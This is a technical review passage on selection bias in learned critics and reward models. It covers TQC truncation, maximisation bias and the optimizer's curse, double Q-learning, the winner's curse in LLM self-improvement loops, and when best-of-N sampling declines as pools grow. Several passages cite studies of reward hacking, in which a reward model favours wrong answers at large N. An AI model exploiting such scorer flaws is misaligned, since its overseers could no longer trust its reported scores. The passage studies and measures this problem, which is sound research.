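Kuznetsov and colleagues measured the effect in a problem with one state, a continuous range of actions and noisy rewards, where they could calculate the true values. They compared TQC with averaging several critics' estimates and with taking the lowest estimate, a common remedy for overestimation. Over 100 runs, TQC had the smallest bias and the smallest variation in error across actions. The variation matters more for ranking, because an error that is the same for every action doesn't change their order. Taking the lowest estimate is also a coarse correction, because a developer can adjust it only by adding or removing a whole critic, whereas dropping one more atom out of 125 in TQC changes the target only slightly.

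TQC corrects the critic's overestimates by cutting off the top of the return distribution, but some of what it removes is real return rather than error. The more an action's returns vary, the more its estimate falls. For example, an option that returns 1 with probability 0.63 and otherwise 0 is better on average than a certain 0.6. Without the top 8 per cent of its distribution, its estimate is (0.63 − 0.08)/0.92, or just under 0.60, so the critic ranks the certain option higher. An upper expectile has the opposite bias and favours options with variable returns. When candidates differ in risk, either method can therefore rank them differently from their mean returns.

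Developers have to find the number of atoms to drop by trial. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose a separate number for each simulated robot, from zero to five per critic. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the results are sensitive to this number and that the best choice differs between environments. The right number depends on how much the critic overestimates returns before truncation, so a developer needs actual returns to compare with the critic's estimates.

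## Allowing for the inflation that comes from picking the highest score

Even when a critic is right on average about every candidate, the highest score tends to be too high, an effect called maximisation bias. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) describes it in Q-learning, which trains a critic on targets that contain the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

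### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a critic scores N candidates, and its error on each of them averages zero. Write s for a score and v for a true value. Then

$$s_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; s_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{best}} \;\ge\; s_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{best}}$$

where "best" means the candidate with the highest true value. The left inequality holds because no candidate is worth more than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no candidate scores higher than the chosen one. The final difference is the critic's error on one fixed candidate, so it averages zero. The inflation of the winning score must then average zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this proof, which works for any distribution of errors, independent or not.

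The size of the inflation depends on the distribution. If all candidates have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average inflation is σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. That maximum is 0.85 for N = 3, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64, so quadrupling the pool from 16 to 64 increases the inflation by only about a third.

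Real differences between candidates reduce the inflation. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures below come from their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixed a fault in the original simulation. The 2006 paper gave an inflation of only 0.22 for Δ = 1.

| Separation Δ | Average inflation | Chance of choosing the best option |
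|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The inflation is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when a wrong choice costs nothing.

Errors that all candidates share, such as those from a critic underestimating how hard a prompt is, do not add to maximisation bias. If the errors on any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, picking the highest-scoring of several equally good candidates inflates the score √(1 − ρ) times as much as it would if the errors were independent, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation.

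### An inflated score can still belong to a good choice

Now suppose the candidates' true values differ, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic adds independent normal errors with the same standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 16 scores then averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so a candidate's true value is on average half its score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.25.

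| Candidates | Average winning score | Winner's average true value | Best available true value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

With 16 candidates, half of the winning score is inflation, but the winner's true value is still 1.25, compared with an average of 0 for a random pick. With 64 candidates, the inflation and the winner's true value both rise from 1.25 to 1.66. Inflation alone therefore does not make selection harmful.

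In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give an identity that relates inflation to regret in experiments comparing several treatments. Regret equals the amount by which the winning score exceeds the chosen option's true value, minus the amount by which it exceeds the best option's true value. In the example with 16 candidates, these amounts average 1.25 and 0.73, so the average regret is 0.52. A correction that makes the reported value more accurate does not change this regret unless it also changes which option is chosen.

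This reassuring result depends on the critic's errors being normally distributed, since occasional very large errors can stop a bigger pool from helping. It also requires the critic to be equally uncertain about every candidate.

### When some scores are less certain than others

Suppose three quarters of a pool are familiar candidates, each worth 1, and the critic scores them exactly. The rest are unfamiliar and worth 0, and their scores have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so every score is right on average.

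| Candidates | Chance that an unfamiliar one wins | Winner's average true value | Average value of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.75 |

Here, picking the highest score does worse than choosing at random, and a larger pool makes it worse still, because a single unfamiliar candidate overrated by more than 1 outscores all the familiar ones.

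Missing data can produce unequal errors even when the data contain no noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted a separate curve to the value of each of ten actions. All ten actions were equally good in every state, and the curves were fitted to exact values, but each curve lacked data for a different pair of neighbouring states. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. With more flexible curves, which matched the training points exactly, both the errors at the missing states and the overestimation grew.

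Hui, Courville and Bacon (2023), in *Double Gumbel Q-Learning*, provide some evidence that the size of a neural critic's errors varies from state to state. They recorded the gap between a critic's estimate and its training target in a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A normal distribution with a single fixed spread matched the centre of these gaps but not their spread, and a distribution whose spread varied by state fitted better. This evidence is indirect, because a gap from the training target is not necessarily an error in true value, and a ranking depends on differences between candidates in the same state. A developer who sees such variation still has good reason to check whether unfamiliar candidates win more often than they should.

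### How bootstrapping multiplies the bias

When a critic only chooses among finished estimates, the bias enters once. In Q-learning it enters the training targets as well. Suppose that picking the highest estimate adds a constant b in every state, and let B be the resulting bias in Q. The estimates for the next state are already too high by B, and taking their maximum adds b. After discounting, this gives

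$$B = \gamma(B+b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bias grows to 99b. The formula assumes that b is the same in every state and throughout training, that each target includes only one observed reward, that the task never ends and that the critic fits its targets exactly. In practice, b usually falls as the estimates improve, and it is small wherever one action is clearly best. Including more observed rewards in each target also reduces the bias. With ten observed rewards before each bootstrapped estimate, and the other assumptions unchanged, the bias at γ = 0.99 grows to about 9.5b instead of 99b.

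B would not change the ranking if it were the same everywhere, but in a task that ends, a candidate accumulates more bias the longer it takes to finish. With γ = 0.99, a route with 5 bootstrapped steps remaining gains about 4.9b and one with 50 gains about 39b, so the critic may score the slower route higher.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out how accurate a critic must be for a task with a single reward of 1 at the goal. If n actions are equally good and their errors are uniform between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by

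$$b = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. They show that if this happens at every step, learning should fail once γ exceeds 1/(1 + b). At that discount factor the accumulated bias γb/(1 − γ) is exactly 1, as large as the reward itself, so states far from the goal look as valuable as the goal. For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the limit is γ = 0.9375. This is a worst case, but their simulated robot, which also had five actions, failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, the learned values were often more than 10 above their targets, although the robot could never earn more than 1.

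A roulette experiment in *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how this inflation can affect choices. Van Hasselt trained a critic, with a discount factor of 0.95, to choose between 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an average loss of 5.3 cents, and walking away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. These values were nearly equal, as they should have been, but far above the value of walking away.

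The formula for constant bias explains at most 76 cents of the $22, because the bets differ by at most 4 cents and 19 × 0.04 = 0.76. Most of the inflation must therefore date from earlier in training, when the estimates were noisier. Van Hasselt used a learning rate that fell with every update, so the critic's old errors shrank very slowly. A critic's estimates can remain badly inflated long after they stop looking noisy.

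### Shrinking scores towards the pool mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. For normal true values and errors, this means moving each score s towards the pool mean m:

$$\text{shrunk score} = m + h\,(s-m), \qquad h = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values}+\text{variance of errors}}$$

The number h is the reliability ratio. In the example with 16 candidates, h is 0.5, so multiplying the average winning score of 2.50 by h gives the correct value of 1.25.

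An engineer who knows the size of the errors can estimate h. Suppose 16 partial solutions are each scored from 16 completions, with a standard error of roughly 0.125, and the scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The variance of the scores is 0.0256, and sampling error accounts for about 0.0156 of it. The remaining 0.0100 comes from real differences, so h is 0.0100/0.0256, or about 0.39. A winning score of 0.78 then shrinks toward the mean, to 0.61. The size of a learned critic's errors can't be calculated from the number of completions, so the engineer has to compare some of its scores with actual returns.

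If h is the same for all candidates, shrinking preserves their order and changes only the reported value.

When a critic scores some candidates less reliably than others, the difference can change which candidate should be chosen. Suppose the true values again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for eight familiar candidates and 2 for eight unfamiliar ones. The reliability ratios are then 0.8 and 0.2. The top-scoring familiar candidate has an average score of 1.59 and an average true value of 1.27, while the top-scoring unfamiliar one has an average score of 3.18 and an average true value of 0.64. Raw scores therefore usually favour the unfamiliar candidate, even though its true value is lower on average. Multiplying each score by its own reliability ratio corrects this by reducing the average top scores to 1.27 and 0.64.

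These ratios and the distribution of true values are difficult to know. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions are supposed to come from. Mudd (2025) proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each online experiment, partly to make the results less sensitive to the assumed distribution. Shrinking towards the pool mean also does not remove any error that all candidates share, since the mean includes that error.

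### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Double Q-learning takes a different approach. Van Hasselt trains two critics, Q_A and Q_B, on separate experiences. At each update, the algorithm picks one of them at random to train. When it trains Q_A, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s',a^*\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')$$

When double Q-learning trains Q_A, it uses Q_A to choose the action and Q_B to value it. It reverses these roles when it trains Q_B. An overestimate in Q_A may determine which action is chosen, but that error doesn't enter the target. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning's estimates approached the true values much faster than those of ordinary Q-learning.

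The method can underestimate the value of the best action, because Q_A sometimes chooses another one. Suppose the two available actions are worth 1 and 0, and Q_A chooses the worse one a fifth of the time. The value used in the target then averages 0.8 instead of 1. Van Hasselt proves that this bias is never positive and is zero only if Q_A always chooses an action with the highest true value. If all actions are equally good, which is when ordinary Q-learning's estimates are most inflated, the double estimate is correct on average.

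When one critic picks a candidate from a pool, a second unbiased critic with independent errors gives the right value for that candidate on average. In the example with 16 candidates, that average is 1.25, and the best available value is 1.77, so the regret is 0.52. The second critic's score is therefore too low only when it is used to estimate the best candidate's value.

Splitting the data makes the choice less reliable. If each critic learns from half of it and the error variance doubles, the reliability ratio for choosing falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the winner's average true value falls from 1.25 to 1.02. Van Hasselt recovers some of this loss by averaging both critics when the system chooses an action to perform. But if the choice is based on the average, neither critic can then independently estimate the winner's value. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, splitting the data gave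 the least biased estimates when options were similar, but choosing by the uncorrected averages worked best for keeping regret low.

The two critics' errors also need to be independent. If both learned from the same biased data, they may overrate the same candidate. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Double DQN, a version that takes little extra computation. Its second critic is an older copy of the first, so their errors are only partly independent. On Atari games, its estimates were still much closer to the returns actually obtained than those of the standard method, DQN. It also scored much higher on several games. In two games where DQN overestimated extremely, DQN's scores dropped when the overestimation began, which suggests that the inflation had disturbed the ranking. Clipped double critics and larger ensembles lower the estimates further.

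### Repeated selection in self-improvement loops

Some language-model systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of questions and keeping it if it scores higher than the current version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much these loops overstate their progress. In the main experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each round produced four rewrites. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 questions that were not used for selection. Fixed rules marked the answers, so the inflation came from using few questions and included none of the errors a learned critic would add.

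When the same 16 questions were used for selection in every round, the final instruction's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Gains in held-out accuracy varied much more between tasks. With 16 questions, the smallest model still gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy on TREC. On Banking77, its selection score rose by 12.5 points, but its held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. A reader could not tell these two cases apart from the reported gain alone.

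Loops are especially vulnerable because good proposals soon become rare. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction. Hu and Tang work through the case of a rewrite that is truly worse by e, when the measurement error is normal with standard deviation e. It outscores the current instruction only if its error exceeds e, and in those cases the error averages 1.53e. The measured gain therefore averages 0.53e, although the true change is a loss of e.

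The inflation may be smaller in later rounds because, once a lucky instruction has been adopted, new rewrites must beat its inflated score. This makes the loop less likely to replace an instruction, but it may also keep a mediocre one in place. With 16 questions, when the instruction being replaced had itself won an earlier round, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, whereas a model based on fresh questions predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang consider this consistent with such a "lock-in" effect, but they did not isolate the cause.

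They also tested shrinkage on single rounds from recorded runs. When the loop used 16 questions to select the winner, the winner's advantage over the average rewrite on fresh questions was only 1 to 51 per cent of what the loop had measured. A reliability ratio like the one above predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, although it predicted too large a fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous. Over whole runs, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings. Shrinkage cannot remove the error that all rewrites in a round share because they are compared with the same instruction on the same questions.

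More careful acceptance rules did not improve the final instructions. One rule used an earlier pilot run to estimate each rewrite's true gain and accepted the rewrite only if the estimate was positive. Another chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. They ended 2.1 and 1.6 points, respectively, below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored higher. Neither difference was statistically clear, but the results give no reason to expect that correcting for inflation will improve choices over a whole run.

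Using more selection questions also leaves less of a fixed budget for search. Hu and Tang found that when GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, used 16 questions, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points but the real gain was 19.2. Using 256 questions almost eliminated the overstatement but did not detectably increase the real gain, because the smaller set had allowed about ten times as much search.

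Fresh questions gave the most dependable correction. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took about a tenth of the resources the loop used, removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

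## Predicting whether more candidates will help or harm

Correcting an inflated score gives a better estimate of the winner's value, but it does not show whether a larger pool would have produced a better winner. A critic whose errors are normally distributed, with the same spread for every candidate, keeps choosing better as the pool grows. A critic that badly overrates a few unfamiliar candidates may choose almost nothing else. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, and Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, both find that the outcome depends on how good the critic's very highest-ranked candidates really are.

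### The rank calibration curve

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a critic's ranks are enough to predict the result. A candidate's rank u is again the share of the generator's outputs that score below it. The rank calibration curve c(u) is the average true value of candidates at rank u.

The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, so the winner's expected true value is

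$$V_N = \int_0^1 c(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This identity holds for independent samples without tied scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derived the underlying framework, and Gui and colleagues build on it. If each answer is either correct or incorrect, V_N is the accuracy of best-of-N.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) on score quantile u shifts towards the top ranks. The probability that the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 47 per cent at N = 64 and 92 per cent at N = 256. A fault confined to that top 1 per cent barely changes a critic's average error, but when N is large it can determine which candidate is chosen in most cases.

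*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works through the simple case of a scorer that only accepts or rejects answers. Suppose 30 per cent of answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones. It accepts 31 per cent of all answers, and 77 per cent of those are correct. The rank calibration curve is a single step, from 0.09 for rejected answers to 0.77 for accepted ones. Accuracy rises from 0.30 at N = 1 to 0.62 at N = 4 and 0.77 at N = 16, then levels off because the pool almost always contains an accepted answer by that point and the scorer ranks all accepted answers equally.

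One more candidate changes the choice only if it beats the current winner. The current winner is below rank u with probability u^N, and the new candidate is above u with probability 1 − u. Multiplying these gives the probability that the choice jumps across u, so

$$V_{N+1} - V_N = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dc(u)$$

where dc(u) is the change in the curve at u. The weight u^N(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The value of a 17th candidate therefore depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the 94th percentile, and that of a 65th candidate on the slope near the 98th.

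If the rank calibration curve c(u) never falls, no term in this integral is negative, so adding a candidate never hurts best-of-N on average. Gui and colleagues also prove that V_N never has more turning points than c(u). If c(u) rises to one peak and then falls all the way to the top rank, V_N also has one peak and never rises again after it. A dip in the middle of c(u) may not make V_N fall at all, because higher ranks can make up for it.

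To estimate the curve, an engineer needs a pool of K candidates per prompt with known true values. If one draws N of the K at random, the candidate with the jth-lowest score wins with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}$$

One labelled pool therefore gives V_N for every N up to K without new sampling. V_N is usually an average over prompts, so it can rise even if accuracy falls on some of them.

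### When errors have the same distribution for every candidate

Gui and colleagues assume that a candidate's score is its true value plus an error independent of that value, and that true values have an upper and a lower limit. Under these assumptions, what happens in large pools depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and the other half 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5 requires an error of 4 if the candidate is good and an error of 5 if it is worthless. How strongly that score indicates a good candidate therefore depends on how much more common an error of 4 is than an error of 5. It is 90 times as common if errors are normal. It is 4.1 times as common for Laplace errors, whose density falls by a constant factor with each unit of distance, and only 2.3 times as common for a heavy-tailed Student's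 t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the share of good candidates among those with a given score.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a good candidate, so V_N keeps rising towards the highest possible true value, but very slowly. When true values are 0 or 1, the remaining gap shrinks more slowly than any power of N. With Laplace errors, the curve levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the more extreme a score is, the more likely it is to come from an extreme error. The top of the curve then returns to the average of all candidates, and best-of-N with a very large pool does no better than a random pick.

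Whether c(u) can fall depends on whether the error is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors are log-concave. Gui and colleagues prove that c(u) never falls for log-concave errors, whatever the distribution of true values. For any other error, c(u) falls somewhere for at least one mix of good and bad candidates. Even if only a small fraction of errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normal, V_N eventually returns to the average, because the most extreme scores all come from the heavy-tailed errors.

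Simulations with pools of up to 512 candidates matched these predictions. The true values were spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the correlation between score and true value ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. No setting with normal or Laplace errors showed a clear decline, but the four heaviest-tailed error types produced one at every correlation. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss after it from 0.50 to 0.30. A more accurate critic with the same type of error therefore delays and reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it.

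### When errors are larger for poor candidates

The premise that errors are independent of true value is the one most likely to fail in practice. It failed in the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates, where selection did worse than random choice even though the errors were normally distributed.

The reason lies in the normal density. For a candidate with true value v and error spread σ(v), the logarithm of the density at score s contains the term

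$$-\frac{(s-v)^2}{2\,\sigma(v)^2}$$

When s is extreme, the dominant term is −s²/(2σ(v)²), which depends on v only through the spread σ(v). The highest scores therefore come from the candidates with the largest errors. As N grows, V_N approaches the true value of those candidates, which is below the pool average if they are poor.

Gui and colleagues simulated this with errors 7.4 times as large for the worst candidates as for the best. At four of the six correlations, V_N peaked (at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32) and then declined. The largest decline was 1.94, which took V_N below random selection. In one of the four settings where V_N declined, the critic still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. When Gui and colleagues reversed the pattern, so that the best candidates had the largest errors, V_N rose all the way to N = 512. Uneven errors are harmful only if they are largest for low-value candidates.

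### The crossover between correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues study the same problem for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring incorrect one, so they compare how quickly the two top scores grow as N increases.

Assume that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The largest of m normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). If a share p of answers is correct, a pool of n contains about pn correct and (1 − p)n incorrect answers. For large n, the logarithms of both numbers are close to log n. The two maxima are therefore about equal when

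$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$$

Solving for n gives the crossover

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean score and incorrect answers have the wider spread. In small pools the difference in means matters more and selection helps, but in large pools the difference in spread matters more.

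Suppose the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then n* = exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7. If half of all answers are correct, the exact accuracy is as follows.

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The best pool size is 5, not 7. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale rather than the exact optimum, because the derivation ignores the share of correct answers and uses a rough approximation for the maxima. If only a tenth of the answers were correct, the best pool size would be slightly larger, but n* would not change. The formula is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000.

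In this example, extra candidates stop helping at roughly the crossover, n*, where accuracy is about 0.64. Selection is still more accurate than a random pick well past that point, until about N = 64.

If the scores are normally distributed, four patterns are possible, depending on which group has the higher mean and which has the wider spread. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists the same four shapes for the true-value curve.

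| Higher mean | Wider spread | From N = 1 to N = 2 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Accuracy rises | Approaches 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy rises | Approaches 0 |
| Incorrect | Correct | Accuracy falls | Approaches 1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Accuracy falls | Approaches 0 |

A test with two candidates per prompt therefore shows only whether selection helps at first. In the third pattern, an engineer relying on this test would reject a critic that works well with large pools.

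### The tail-excess statistic

To find out whether the top of the ranking is sound, Gui and colleagues compare it with the whole pool. For a threshold τ, such as 0.875 for the top eighth of ranks, the tail excess is

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(c(u)-\bar c\,\big)\,du$$

where c̄ is the average true value of all candidates. With 32 candidates per prompt, the top-eighth excess is the average true value of the four highest-scoring candidates minus that of all 32. If 55 per cent of the top four are correct and 60 per cent of the whole pool, the excess is −0.05, and a random pick would beat a random choice from the top four.

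The statistic uses only ranks, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it. Computing it requires known true values. Gui and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no labels and uses only the spread of the top scores, but it was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help.

More candidates can lower accuracy even when the tail excess is positive. In the crossover example with half the answers correct, the top eighth of ranks has an excess of +0.13, but accuracy falls steadily beyond N = 5. The top 1 per cent has an excess of −0.09. The width of the band has to match the intended pool size, because best-of-N mostly draws on the top 1/N of ranks. The top eighth is a fair guide to pools of about 8. Pools of about 100 require the top 1 per cent, which an engineer can measure only with at least 100 labelled candidates per prompt.

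### How often decline occurs on real pools

Gui and colleagues conducted the broadest survey, using PPE, a public collection of answers with known correctness. PPE covers mathematics (MATH), difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval), with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers to all five tasks, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

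Six of the 65 pairs had a negative top-eighth excess, and all six were on the programming task.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
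| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The four models whose best N is 1 did worse than random selection as soon as they had more than one candidate to choose from.

These failures also showed in the overall ranking, where all six models had a rank accuracy close to or below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Low rank accuracy predicted where limiting N would help almost as well as the tail excess did, and the difference was not statistically clear. The 83 per cent critic that fails only at the top comes from simulation. Such a critic may exist in practice, but this collection contains no clear example.

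The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. The tail excess of Eurus-7B was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the other five reward models also had a positive excess for some generators and a negative one for others. Results from one generator are therefore weak evidence about another. The incorrect programs at the top of the rankings were about 13 per cent longer than other incorrect programs, and were more likely to parse without errors and to include a description of the function. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

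A second experiment used larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it, which gave 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and input format. None of the eight curves with the question included showed a statistically clear decline.

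Accuracy clearly declined in only one case, when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the question. It peaked at N = 4 and was 0.060 lower at N = 256 (95 per cent interval 0.032 to 0.088). The excess in the top 1 per cent of ranks was −0.031, compared with +0.054 when the model also saw the question.

A control experiment suggests that hiding the question is not enough to make a critic fail. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the usual conversation format, the peak moved to N = 96 and the loss shrank to a statistically unclear 0.008. In the failing case, the answer had taken the place of the user's message, so the change of format may have done more damage than the missing information. Giving a reward model text in an unfamiliar layout may therefore cause a decline that would not otherwise occur.

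Yano and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They studied 2,878 pairs of problems and generators in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers per pair. In 71 per cent of the cases they examined, correct answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of incorrect answers were more spread out. If scores are normally distributed, this pattern leads to a decline in accuracy as more candidates are added.

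This 71 per cent is not an observed rate of decline, because the crossover, n*, may lie far beyond any practical pool size. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems, n* is roughly 70, based on the average statistics of one Skywork reward model. But for Pythia-12B and a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the two spreads are so similar that n* is astronomically large.

The scores are also often not normally distributed. For most of the reward models on GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail towards low values than towards high ones. Some of the wider spread therefore comes from very low scores, which can never be the highest in a pool. When one of the Skywork models scored Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 9 per cent of the sets of incorrect answers.

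Yano and colleagues observed accuracy falling on some problems while it rose overall. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 0.326 at N = 32 to 0.373 at N = 8,192. On the subset where they identified reward hacking, accuracy stayed near 0.16 up to N = 512 and then fell to 0.037. Some of this fall is due to how they chose the subset, which consists of problems on which selection goes wrong. At N = 8,192, the candidates also include the highest-scoring of the 10,000 answers more than half the time, so the result for each problem depends heavily on that one answer.

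The two sets of findings are compatible. Average accuracy over a whole benchmark seldom declines at ordinary pool sizes, even though accuracy on particular problems can collapse, because gains on other problems offset the losses.

Smaller studies suggest that the risk extends beyond programming. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) measured best-of-N with up to 30 candidates in 15 combinations of personalised text task and reward model. In two of them, adding candidates barely changed quality because the scores had almost no useful relation to it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an example in which a robot's candidate movements got higher scores as N rose from 5 to 50, while their value in an unperturbed simulator fell.

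### Why a rising curve proves nothing about larger pools

Suppose true values run from 0 to 1 and a critic ranks candidates perfectly, except that every candidate in the top 0.1 per cent of its ranking has a true value of 0. Then c(u) = u up to 0.999 and 0 above it, and the identity gives these results.

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

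In tests with pools of up to 16 candidates, the faulty critic's performance is still rising at N = 16. A critic without the fault would reach 0.94 at that size, but the difference between the two is less than 0.02, which sampling error could easily hide. With 1,024 candidates, the faulty critic does worse than a random pick.

Gui and colleagues prove that this is always possible. If two rank calibration curves differ only in the top share δ of ranks, and true values lie between 0 and 1, their expected results differ by at most

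$$1-(1-\delta)^N \le N\delta$$

For any curve measured up to a pool size of K, another curve can match it as closely as one likes up to K and still return to the average of all candidates in larger pools. Using more labelled prompts reduces the sampling error up to K but does not rule out this later return. Testing a larger pool extends the tested range, but it is expensive and leaves the same doubt about even larger pools. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for such curves, identifies generating the answers as the main cost, ahead of labelling them.

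In simulations by Gui and colleagues, V_N was still rising at N = 512 when the errors followed Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. But this distribution has heavy tails, so V_N must eventually return to the average.

Gui and colleagues therefore suggest examining the errors directly by plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above a threshold s, against s. The line falls ever more steeply if errors are normal, becomes straight if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed. The plot gives some indication of what to expect from pools larger than those tested, but only if errors are independent of true value, and it needs many high-scoring incorrect answers. Gui and colleagues did not try it on PPE, where each prompt had only 32 answers.

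## Testing whether a critic ranks candidates correctly

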